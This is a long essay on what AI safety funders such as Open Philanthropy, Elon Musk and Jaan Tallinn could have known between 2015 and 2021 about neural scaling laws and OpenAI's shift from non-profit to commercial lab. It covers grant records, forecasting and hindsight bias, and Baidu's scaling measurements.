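# What AI safety funders could have known about scaling and the AI laboratories, 2015 to 2021

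## The funders, their early bets and how to judge what was knowable

Between 2015 and 2021 a small number of donors and investors put money into reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it paid for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or accident. Some went to the laboratories building the systems, in the hope that cautious people inside a leading laboratory would make its work safer. The best-known recipient, OpenAI, began in December 2015 as a non-profit. It now sells AI products to a mass market and has Microsoft as a major investor, and one of its founding donors has sued it over the change.

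Whether the funders should have foreseen this depends on what they could have known when they made each payment. The two most important questions are how much AI would improve just from training larger models, and how the laboratories would change once that training became expensive.

### Who paid for what

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, took part. On 15 January CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that he advised, reported his gift of $10 million for grants on safe AI. FLI picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants for a first round of about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Musk's money covered $6 million of that, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because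 good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Open Philanthropy noted afterwards that deep learning, the technique on which OpenAI built its later products, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. One possible reason was that some strong applicants had withdrawn over the small budgets.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016), a notice from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, dates Open Philanthropy's first grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to August 2016. MIRI was a small group working on the mathematics of safe AI. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year, but doubted the research and gave $500,000. A year later, an outstanding machine-learning researcher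 praised one of MIRI's results, and Open Philanthropy raised its support while remaining, on balance, sceptical. The size of the 2020 grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6,243,750, while Open Philanthropy lists $7,703,750, perhaps because of a later top-up.

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge's ruling in Musk's lawsuit, puts his gifts to OpenAI at about $38 million. He gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and paid $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. OpenAI (2024) reports less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. A large part of the money from other donors was Open Philanthropy's $30 million, which came with a board seat.

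Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, was an early investor in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. OpenAI (2018) named him among its new donors. In 2021 he led the first investment round of Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had started. Anthropic (2021) listed Moskovitz among the other investors.

| Date | Who paid | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
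| January 2015 | Musk | FLI grants programme | $10 million, of which $6 million for the first round | Open Philanthropy |
| Mid-2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI grants programme | $1.19 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 to September 2020 | Musk | OpenAI | about $38 million | FindLaw |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $0.5 million | Good Ventures |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
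| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2018 | Tallinn | OpenAI (gift) | no figure announced | OpenAI |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years, before a top-up | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $6.2 or $7.7 million | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy |
| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz and others | Anthropic (shares) | $124 million in all | Anthropic |

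These bets gave the funders very different access to information about the laboratories. Musk co-chaired OpenAI and sat on its board until February 2018. He gave much of his money through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors can recommend how the money is used but no longer own it. Donors without a board seat, such as Tallinn in 2018, had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell them.

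### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple curve to them. The weights are called parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by how many it has. Deep learning means using networks with many layers.

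The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The program tries an example, measures its error (called the loss), works out which small change to each parameter would shrink that error, makes the changes and moves on to the next example. A language model predicts the next word of a text (strictly the next token, a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss on a word is 1.39 when *p* is one quarter, 0.69 when *p* is one half and zero when *p* is 1. Researchers judge a model by its loss on text outside the training data, since a model can memorise what it has seen.

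Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Language models of the usual design need about six operations per parameter for every word they train on, so a model with 100 million parameters trained on a billion words needs roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute and roughly quadruples the cost.

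Scaling means making a model larger and training it on more data with more compute, while leaving its basic design mostly unchanged. To judge scaling, a funder had to find out whether loss keeps falling as models grow, whether it falls smoothly enough to predict, and whether lower loss brings abilities that people care about. The evidence can be strong on one of these questions and thin on the others.

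### Eight later developments

The judgement of the funders turns on eight things that happened after some or all of these bets.

1. Models improved predictably with scale, so that small training runs could forecast the loss of large ones.
2. The cost of training the largest models rose steeply.
3. OpenAI took investors. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company whose investors' returns had a ceiling and which the non-profit controlled.
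4. OpenAI came to depend on a large technology company. Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion and became the only supplier of its cloud computing.
5. OpenAI published less openly. Under the same deal Microsoft got one model to itself for a year, during which OpenAI could not release it as open source.
6. Safety-minded staff left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Anthropic.
7. Mass-market products arrived, and a commercial race with them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft agreed to put in another $10 billion two months later.
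8. The non-profit and its early funders lost control. By February 2022, as the court record in FindLaw shows, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was sharing plans with Microsoft whose aims included removing the non-profit "from formal control".

Musk's suit concerned the eighth development and much of the third. The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had filed too late. It did not rule on the merits, as Fortune reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

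The eight developments are far from independent. If loss falls predictably with scale, a laboratory has a reason to buy more compute. Once compute costs more than donors will give, the laboratory needs investors or a rich partner, and either will want something in return. Donors gave OpenAI's non-profit about $135 million in total, and Microsoft's first agreement was worth more than seven times that. So a funder with good reason to expect the first two developments also had some reason to expect the next three.

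### Four grades of knowledge

A fair judgement of a decision made in March 2017 can use only documents written before then, even if they were released years later. OpenAI has published a February 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told Musk that massive computer clusters help but "play a less important role" than powerful ideas. The email is good evidence of a founder's opinion in 2016, but it does not show what an outsider could have read then.

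Recollections are weaker evidence. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's suit at the time, which gave it a motive to describe the need as obvious early. The court's summary of the 2017 papers supports the general point, but not the figure.

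What people knew at a given date falls into four grades:

- Public knowledge is what anyone could read. OpenAI's statement of February 2018 that it would ramp up its spending on computing belongs here.
- Some knowledge was available to a funder who asked experts. For the 2016 MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review MIRI's work. The advisers strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario was therefore on the table, in a funder's own files, before the OpenAI grant.
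- Insider knowledge belonged to staff, board members, advisers and sometimes large donors. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP in August 2018, more than six months before the public heard of the company.
- Some things nobody knew. How a model far larger than any yet trained would behave is the standard case, although people could still hold well-founded expectations about it.

The boundaries between the grades are not sharp, and the same fact can belong to different grades for different funders. By March 2017 two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers, so some of its expert advice could come from inside the laboratory it was about to fund. It seems reasonable to judge an organisation giving away $30 million by what its advisers could have told it, and to expect rather less of a private donor without staff.

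### Why a 20% forecast can be right about something that happened

A development "could have been anticipated" if the evidence at the time justified giving it a serious probability. A one-in-five chance is high enough that a careful funder would ask about it before paying or write a condition into the grant, while a one-in-a-hundred chance usually is not. Requiring certainty would be far too strict, since almost nothing about a two-year-old laboratory can be predicted with certainty.

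A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Suppose a funder in 2017 had put the chance that OpenAI would take investors at 20%. OpenAI did take them, but that alone does not make the forecast a mistake, because if someone gives 20% to each of ten unrelated events, about two of them should happen. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower scores are better. For a kind of event that occurs one time in five, always saying 20% gives an average score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, while always saying "never" gives 0.20 and always saying "certainly" gives 0.80. But when the event does occur, the person who said "certainly" scores a perfect 0 and the one who said 20% scores 0.64, so judging them on that occasion alone would favor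 the worse forecaster.

The outcome is still some evidence of how good a forecast was. If an event happens, the odds shift four to one in favor of an 80% forecast over a 20% one, because the event was four times as likely under the first. They shift twenty to one in favor of a 20% forecast over a 1% one. The outcome therefore counts only a little against a funder who said 20%, and more against one who said 1% or never considered the matter.

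The list of eight developments can also mislead, because they are on it only because they happened. If each had an independent 20% chance, all eight would occur about once in 390,000 tries, and a funder who had given those numbers would seem to have forecast badly. But the eight tend to happen together, and someone who in 2015 wrote down forty possible developments and gave each a 20% chance should have expected eight to come true. Any fair test also has to count the developments that people expected and that never happened.

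A bad result also doesn't prove that the bet was a bad one. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it was willing to pay for a "relatively small chance of very large impact", and most bets of that kind fail.

### How knowing the ending changes the estimate

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable after it has happened than it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975, in experiments reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading the account with an added final sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one. For three of these groups, that ending was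 false.

In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an ending rated it more likely than students who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who were not told an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while students who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. On average, being told an ending roughly doubled its apparent odds. At that rate, something that now feels 35% likely would have seemed about 22% likely beforehand.

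Telling the students to ignore the ending hardly helped. The gap was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known it, and 8.7 when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not known it. Anyone judging a funder today also has to guess what people who did not know the outcome would have thought.

The evidence for this is a little uncertain. An online atlas of replications lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found the effect in 890 people, at a moderate size (0.60 standard deviations). The atlas records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Those failures have to be weighed against a very large literature, more than 800 papers by the count of the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012). The bias is probably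 real, but its size in any particular case is unknown.

Fischhoff also found that the ending changed which facts seemed to matter. His account of the Gurkha war mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Students given no ending rated it 4.28, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

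It is easy to make the same mistake with OpenAI's announcement of February 2018, because its sentence about ramping up investment in computing now looks like advance notice of what followed. The same paragraph promises more work on robotics and the video game Dota, and a reader in 2018 could not have told from the announcement alone which of these plans would matter most.

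## Public evidence that larger models improve predictably, before GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given theme. By then researchers had been publishing for years on the effects of giving neural networks more data, parameters and compute, and most of that work was free to read. Much less of this evidence existed before March 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, so a funder deciding in 2018 had noticeably better evidence than one deciding in early 2017.

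### What anyone could read by March 2017

The idea that error falls along a predictable curve goes back at least to the early 1990s. The Baidu researchers Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, went through the older literature, and most of the theoretical papers they found derived a power law:

error = α × *m*^β

Here *m* is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the task, and β is a negative number, usually −0.5 or −1. If β is −0.5, four times as much data halves the error. The derivations relied on assumptions that often fail in real tasks, so they were poor guides to any particular system. But in 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using increasing amounts of text from a billion-word collection, and the programs' errors also seem to follow a power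 law.

Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google before co-founding OpenAI, made a much bolder claim. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), he and his co-authors argued that if some setting of a large network's parameters solves a task, and the labelled examples contain enough information to specify that setting, then ordinary training will find it. In an overview quoted in ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (January 2015), he blamed the failures of earlier decades on small datasets and on slow computers, which had kept networks tiny. By August he had told an interviewer that if you train a very large and deep network on a lot of data "you will almost necessarily succeed", as Beyer (2015) reported in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) taught a Toronto course from his slides under the title *Success is the only possible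 outcome*.

He argued that human neurons are slow, yet people recognise an object in a fraction of a second, so the brain can take only a few steps in sequence, with a huge amount of parallel work at each step. A network of 10 or 15 layers should therefore be able to do the same. This is a good argument about seeing and hearing, which people do almost instantly, but a much weaker one about writing a report or proving a theorem, which take people hours.

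Sutskever was also talking about supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. He told Beyer that unsupervised learning, which does without those answers, had no important application yet, and that he could not even say what one should want from it. GPT-2 learned from unlabelled text. So even a funder who fully believed his confident public statements of 2015 would have had little reason to expect a breakthrough from unsupervised learning.

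In a podcast from the same year, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever said that no theorem guarantees that training will work, but that empirically it does. He recalled that in the early 2000s researchers widely believed that nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers. He said they had paid too little attention to the size of the random numbers from which training starts. The story gives some reason to discount expert pessimism about large networks, but it also means that for years size didn't help, until somebody noticed this detail. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report on talks by Sutskever and Google's Jeff Dean, describes both men admitting that the excitement rested on empirical evidence. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever called his early theory "very incomplete".

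The translation experiment gave mixed support to the idea that larger models do better. The model was a 384-million-parameter LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. Training took about ten days on eight graphics chips. On a standard English-to-French test, five such models working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. An older, phrase-based system scored 33.3, and the best system at the time scored 37.0.

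"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) found that larger models did better, with each extra layer cutting perplexity by nearly 10%. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as someone guessing among 20 equally likely words.) But feeding the English sentences in backwards cut perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7, or 19%, which is about as much as two extra layers, and it took no extra compute. That fits Sutskever's February 2016 email to Musk, in which he ranked computer clusters below ideas.

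Stronger evidence came in December 2015 from the paper on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser. Its first-listed author was Dario Amodei, the Open Philanthropy adviser. His team kept the model at 68 million parameters and trained it on increasing amounts of recorded speech, and Hestness and colleagues describe the resulting fall in word errors as a power law. Unlike Sutskever's remarks, this was a measurement, but it covered only the effect of more data, at one model size and on one task.

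Other writers of the time disagreed about what was driving progress. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay, credits data. Google's breakthrough in Arabic and Chinese translation in 2005 relied on an algorithm published seventeen years earlier and a new collection of 1.8 trillion tokens, and IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with a twenty-year-old method and 8.6 million documents. The essay lists only successes, which weakens its case, because large datasets that led nowhere would have been left out. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) instead credits the latest gains in image recognition to new network designs such as deep residual networks and stochastic depth. One combination of networks had reached an error of 3.08% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, against a reported 5.1% for people.

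Google was meanwhile building the largest language models. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), by Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues, described the leading design. Models of this kind had roughly a billion parameters and were trained on roughly a billion words. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer, Geoffrey Hinton, Jeff Dean and others published *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), by the Baidu researchers Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, cites it for the claim that Google wanted to train a model with a trillion parameters on a trillion words. The proposed method was to combine a great many small networks.

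This was public two months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant. A funder could have learned from it that a very rich company wanted models a thousand times larger than the existing ones, but not what such a model would be able to do.

By March 2017, a diligent outsider should arguably have thought it more likely than not that larger models trained on more data would keep improving at well-defined tasks. The size of the improvement was harder to predict, because nobody had yet measured the rate of improvement across several kinds of task while increasing model size and data together.

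### Baidu's measurements of December 2017

A few months after the grant, Chen Sun and colleagues published a Google study of image classifiers trained on 300 times more images than earlier datasets held. Accuracy kept rising, and they concluded that it rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues found this conclusion curious, since their own results and most earlier ones pointed to a power law.

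A power law and a logarithmic law are hard to tell apart over a modest range. For a language model with a loss of 3.37 and a power-law exponent of −0.066, a hundred times more data brings the loss to 2.49 under the power law and 2.35 under a logarithmic law with the same starting slope. With ten thousand times more data, the predictions differ much more, at 1.84 and 1.32. A logarithmic law must also fail eventually, because with enough data it predicts a loss below zero.

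Hestness and his colleagues measured the curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using strong existing designs for each task. They shuffled each dataset and cut it into pieces, each about twice the size of the last, so that the largest was hundreds of times bigger than the smallest. For each piece, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on separate test data. The work took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics chips, spread over many machines.

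Power laws appeared in all four tasks, but with very different exponents. The right-hand column below is calculated from the exponent β, since halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data.

| Task | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Language model, predicting characters | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
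| Language model, predicting words | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Doubling the data cut the loss of language models by only about 4.5%, so a reader in December 2017 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that scaling worked well for speech and images but very poorly for language. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. But text is far easier to collect than labelled photographs or transcribed speech, because the next word in a document serves as the label.

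Another result was probably more important for funders. Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down but left its slope almost unchanged. The team compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which are built quite differently, and got nearly identical exponents. Changing the training algorithm for the character models shifted the curve by about 5% and barely changed its slope. So a laboratory could test a new design on a small dataset and have some confidence about how it would rank on a large one. The size of the best model was also predictable. For word models, it grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, so ten times more text called for a model about five times larger.

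At the largest sizes the errors tended to drift above the line, starting at 10% of the dataset for word models. The researchers took this as a sign that they had set up the training badly. They retuned the batch size (how many examples the program averages over before each adjustment) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), and the word models came back to the line or just above it. Their diagnosis may well have been right, but if researchers treat every departure from the law as a sign that they should try harder, it is hard to say what would count against the law. The team also kept running out of memory on its chips, and its longest runs took six weeks, so it had no data at the larger sizes where extrapolation would be most interesting.

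The paper measured how error changed as data grew, with model size adjusted to suit the data, so it covered only part of what people now mean by a scaling law. The fuller version came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI related loss separately to model size, data and compute.

### How fast the compute was growing

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a blog post that estimated the computation used in the largest known training runs, from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to DeepMind's Go-playing programs. By these rough estimates, the computation in the biggest runs grew close to elevenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months.

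No budget can keep up with that growth for long. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to about $1.2 billion in three years if the price of compute stayed the same, and falling chip prices would only partly offset the increase. In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, published on the AI Impacts website that July, Ryan Carey estimated that the trend could last another three and a half to ten years, depending on how much anyone would spend and how quickly compute became cheaper.

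In December 2018, Ben Garfinkel argued that the rapid growth in compute described in the post could be a reason to expect slower progress later, though most people took it as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. If recent progress had used far more compute than anyone had realised, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than they had thought. Progress might therefore slow down once spending could no longer rise so quickly.

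Outsiders could also have compared the chart with OpenAI's donations and seen that, if the trend continued, donations were unlikely to keep the laboratory among the leaders for more than a couple of years.

### What a quarter off the loss would cost

The most concrete public calculation is in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, by three members of the Baidu team. Hestness and colleagues presented it at a conference in Washington on 18 February 2019, four days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and it went on a public preprint server only that September. But the exponents came from the 2017 paper, so a patient reader could have done much the same calculation a year earlier.

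The calculation starts from the best word-predicting models of the time, trained on 768 million words. The fitted curve is

loss = 13.0 × words^−0.066

and for 768 million words it gives 3.37, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 29. Hestness and colleagues wanted a loss of 2.48, or a perplexity of about 12. They chose this target because it lies close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of how predictable English can possibly be. It is 26% below the starting point.

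Dividing 3.37 by 2.48 gives 1.36, and raising that to the power 1/0.066 gives a little over 100. The model would therefore need a little over 100 times as much data, or around 77 billion words. Model size grows as the 0.68 power of the data, and 100^0.68 is about 23, so the billion-parameter model would grow to 23.8 billion parameters. Compute for each pass through the text would rise by a factor of about 2,300.

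On one fast chip of the period, a single pass would have taken about 84 years. A version of the LSTM that needed less computation cut the time almost twelvefold in the best case, although a more realistic account of how chips fetch data from memory reduced that gain. Splitting the work across 1,024 chips brought a pass down to 6.2 days. But the model now needed about 126 gigabytes of memory and each chip had 32, so its layers were spread over groups of four chips. The final setup used 2,048 chips and took 7.2 days per pass, with the chips doing useful arithmetic at only 14.5% of their top speed.

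The paper gives no price. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, a week on 2,048 of them costs about $1 million. Training for seven and a half passes through the data, as Sutskever's translation model did, would cost nearly $8 million, though a larger dataset usually needs fewer passes. Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI about $10 million a year, so one such training run could have used up most of a year's grant, even with no failed attempts.

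The character-predicting model that Hestness and colleagues projected was a far worse case than word prediction. It had 146 billion parameters and would have needed about 9,600 years per pass on one chip. Speech and image models would have needed around three months, which made them look practical. Hestness and colleagues thought language would require significant innovation beyond the existing ways of dividing up the work.

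Baidu's language-model curves support both the prediction that bigger would be better and the prediction that better ideas would matter more. Because the exponent in the formula is so small, a modest improvement in design is worth a great deal of data. Lowering the word-model curve by 5% with a better network is equivalent to using 2.2 times as much text, and lowering it by 10% is equivalent to using about five times as much.

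In 2019 it was easy to overlook how far the example extrapolated. The word models behind the curve were trained on at most 40% of their dataset, or about 300 million words, and the target was roughly 250 times that amount. The projection was reasonable because the curve had held over a 400-fold range after tuning, but it was still uncertain because nobody had published results in the range it covered.

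### From lower loss to abilities, and to money

None of these papers showed that a lower loss would bring general abilities, though there was a decent argument that it should. A program that predicts the last word of "The capital of Hungary is" needs some geography, and one that predicts the end of a detective story needs to have followed the plot. But this argument does not show at which loss such abilities appear. A drop in perplexity from 29 to 12 is a precise measure of improvement at guessing words, but it gives almost no indication of whether the model could answer a question or write a working program.

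The psychologist Gary Marcus was the best-known sceptic at the time. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018), he argued that deep learning needs enormous amounts of data, copes badly with situations unlike its training examples, and would have to be combined with other methods to reach general intelligence. Baidu's curves did not refute this, because Hestness and colleagues had drawn their training data and much of their test data from the same sources. The falling error therefore showed that the models were improving on data similar to their training data. A funder who read both papers that winter could reasonably have accepted both the curves and Marcus's argument.

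Sutskever also seems to have doubted that collecting more data would be enough, since he told Beyer that the huge open problem was how to do more with less. The 2017 paper warned that the power law eventually stops, because every real task has some error that no amount of data removes, whether because people mislabelled the examples or because the next word is uncertain. The Baidu team had not reached that limit on any real task and could not say how far off it was.

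A careful reader at the end of 2018 might have given about a 70% chance that language models would keep improving on roughly the same trend through another hundredfold increase in data. The chance that this would produce broad practical abilities was clearly lower. These estimates are guesses, and hindsight probably raises them, but it is hard to find anything in the published record that would justify 95% for either.

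The papers themselves partly explained who would pay for larger models. Hestness and colleagues open by arguing that more accurate models make better products, which more people adopt, giving the company a reason to invest in the next model. Baidu and Google could hope to earn back the cost of a hundred times more data through search, speech and translation, but a laboratory funded by donations had no such income.

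## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in March 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy published a page of about 1,700 words giving its reasons for granting OpenAI $30 million. The page shows what a large donor was willing to say publicly before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. It is an incomplete record, and people at Open Philanthropy may well have thought about topics it doesn't mention. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, and the person who investigated the grant didn't write it. Open Philanthropy also said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain all its thinking about the size of the grant.

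### Paying for a partnership

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for more alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), close study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

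Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but its main reason for the grant was this involvement. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were deliberately working toward transformative AI, its term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The organisation also had to employ top researchers and be advancing the field. Relying largely on its technical advisers, Open Philanthropy decided that OpenAI and DeepMind best met these criteria. Vicarious, an American AI start-up, might have met them too, but it published too little to be sure.

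Open Philanthropy expected leading AI laboratories to become the place to do safety research effectively, particularly if universities fell behind. It also expected that a leading laboratory that took the risks seriously would make the subject more respectable among other researchers and have a say in policy once transformative AI looked close.

The grant was sixty times the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, made seven months earlier. Open Philanthropy explained that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. It also thought that nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so being close to a leading laboratory was worth more than funding any particular line of research.

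Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, before deciding whether to renew the grant. The reviews would cover whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI or in Open Philanthropy's thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leaders, and whether the two organisations still agreed on the main issues. None of these questions was about OpenAI's finances or legal structure.

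### What Open Philanthropy expected and what it left out

Four of its expectations bear on what happened later:

- Transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, "or perhaps even sooner".
- If it did, OpenAI would fairly probably be an extraordinarily important organisation.
- OpenAI might have to become less open. At its launch it had stressed spreading AI widely, and Open Philanthropy had disagreed, because laboratories might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.
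- The two organisations had started from different assumptions, so Open Philanthropy would not be surprised by disagreements in future.

The expectation about openness was partly right. Open Philanthropy had in mind secrecy for safety reasons, which it thought might be good. It did not mention secrecy to benefit a customer or investor, but OpenAI later restricted one model in this way, giving Microsoft exclusive access for a year.

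The grant page has nothing about the cost of training large models, outside investors, a change in OpenAI's legal form or a commercial race. Its only financial point is that OpenAI had significant sources of revenue besides Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share it was providing. Open Philanthropy usually worried about grantees becoming too dependent on it, but the problem with OpenAI turned out to be that all its donors together could not pay for what it wanted to do.

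Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was 22% of the approximately $135 million that donors eventually gave OpenAI, but only 3% of the $1 billion that its backers had pledged at its launch. OpenAI seems to have spent around $30 million in 2017, about a quarter of it on cloud computing, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered roughly a third of its costs.

### The forecast behind the grant

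The 20-year figure came from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post published on 6 May 2016. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly confident a very thorough investigation would also put the chance at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as a chance of at least 10% by 2036.

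He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. The first was to do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that transforms the world. The second was to do, at about the same cost as people, the work that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or most of its wages in 2016. The third was for an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons to become powerful enough to cause a change on that scale.

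Karnofsky began with surveys of experts. The best one he knew of, published in 2014 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had asked leading researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median year they gave for a 10% chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He gave the survey little weight, because he thought most people had answered off the top of their heads. People who agree to answer such questions may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI. But the answers might not have allowed for how fast the field was growing.

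He also looked for trends to extrapolate and found little of use. The main attempts compared the speed of affordable computers with estimates of the human brain's speed. Computers might already have matched the brain, but that would not show that anyone knew how to program them to think.

A long series of conversations with the researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt persuaded Karnofsky most. With three others, they had been drawing up a list of "core open problems", types of reasoning that people could do and machines could not yet do. The list didn't look especially long. Continued work on deep learning might solve many of the problems, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Together, the researchers' estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three further breakthroughs of similar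 importance would be enough.

He wrote that he would have given a much lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would become competitive within 20 years. This makes the 10% more informative than a number chosen to avoid seeming overconfident, but outsiders could not check it because most of the evidence was in private conversations.

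The post contains very little about scaling. Karnofsky said that better hardware had been key to deep learning's success, and that heavy spending on hardware made the victories of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo somewhat less surprising. He cited Baidu's Deep Speech 2 because it beat trained people on three of four transcription tests, but left out its evidence on how errors fell as the training data grew. He also said that unsupervised learning, the approach behind OpenAI's later language models, might prove very hard and slow the whole field.

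A 10% chance of transformative AI over 20 years is about half a percent a year if the risk is constant, or 1.6% over the three years of the grant. Open Philanthropy therefore had almost no reason to expect transformative AI before the grant ended, but it did have reason to ask what a laboratory working towards it would look like after three years and how much money that laboratory would need.

### Christiano's case for existing methods

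Paul Christiano, who by the time of the grant was advising Open Philanthropy and working at OpenAI, made a more direct argument on 19 November 2016. He considered what he called "prosaic AGI", a system that can reproduce human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He argued that researchers could already write programs that might become such a system with enough computing power and adjustment, and he put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%.

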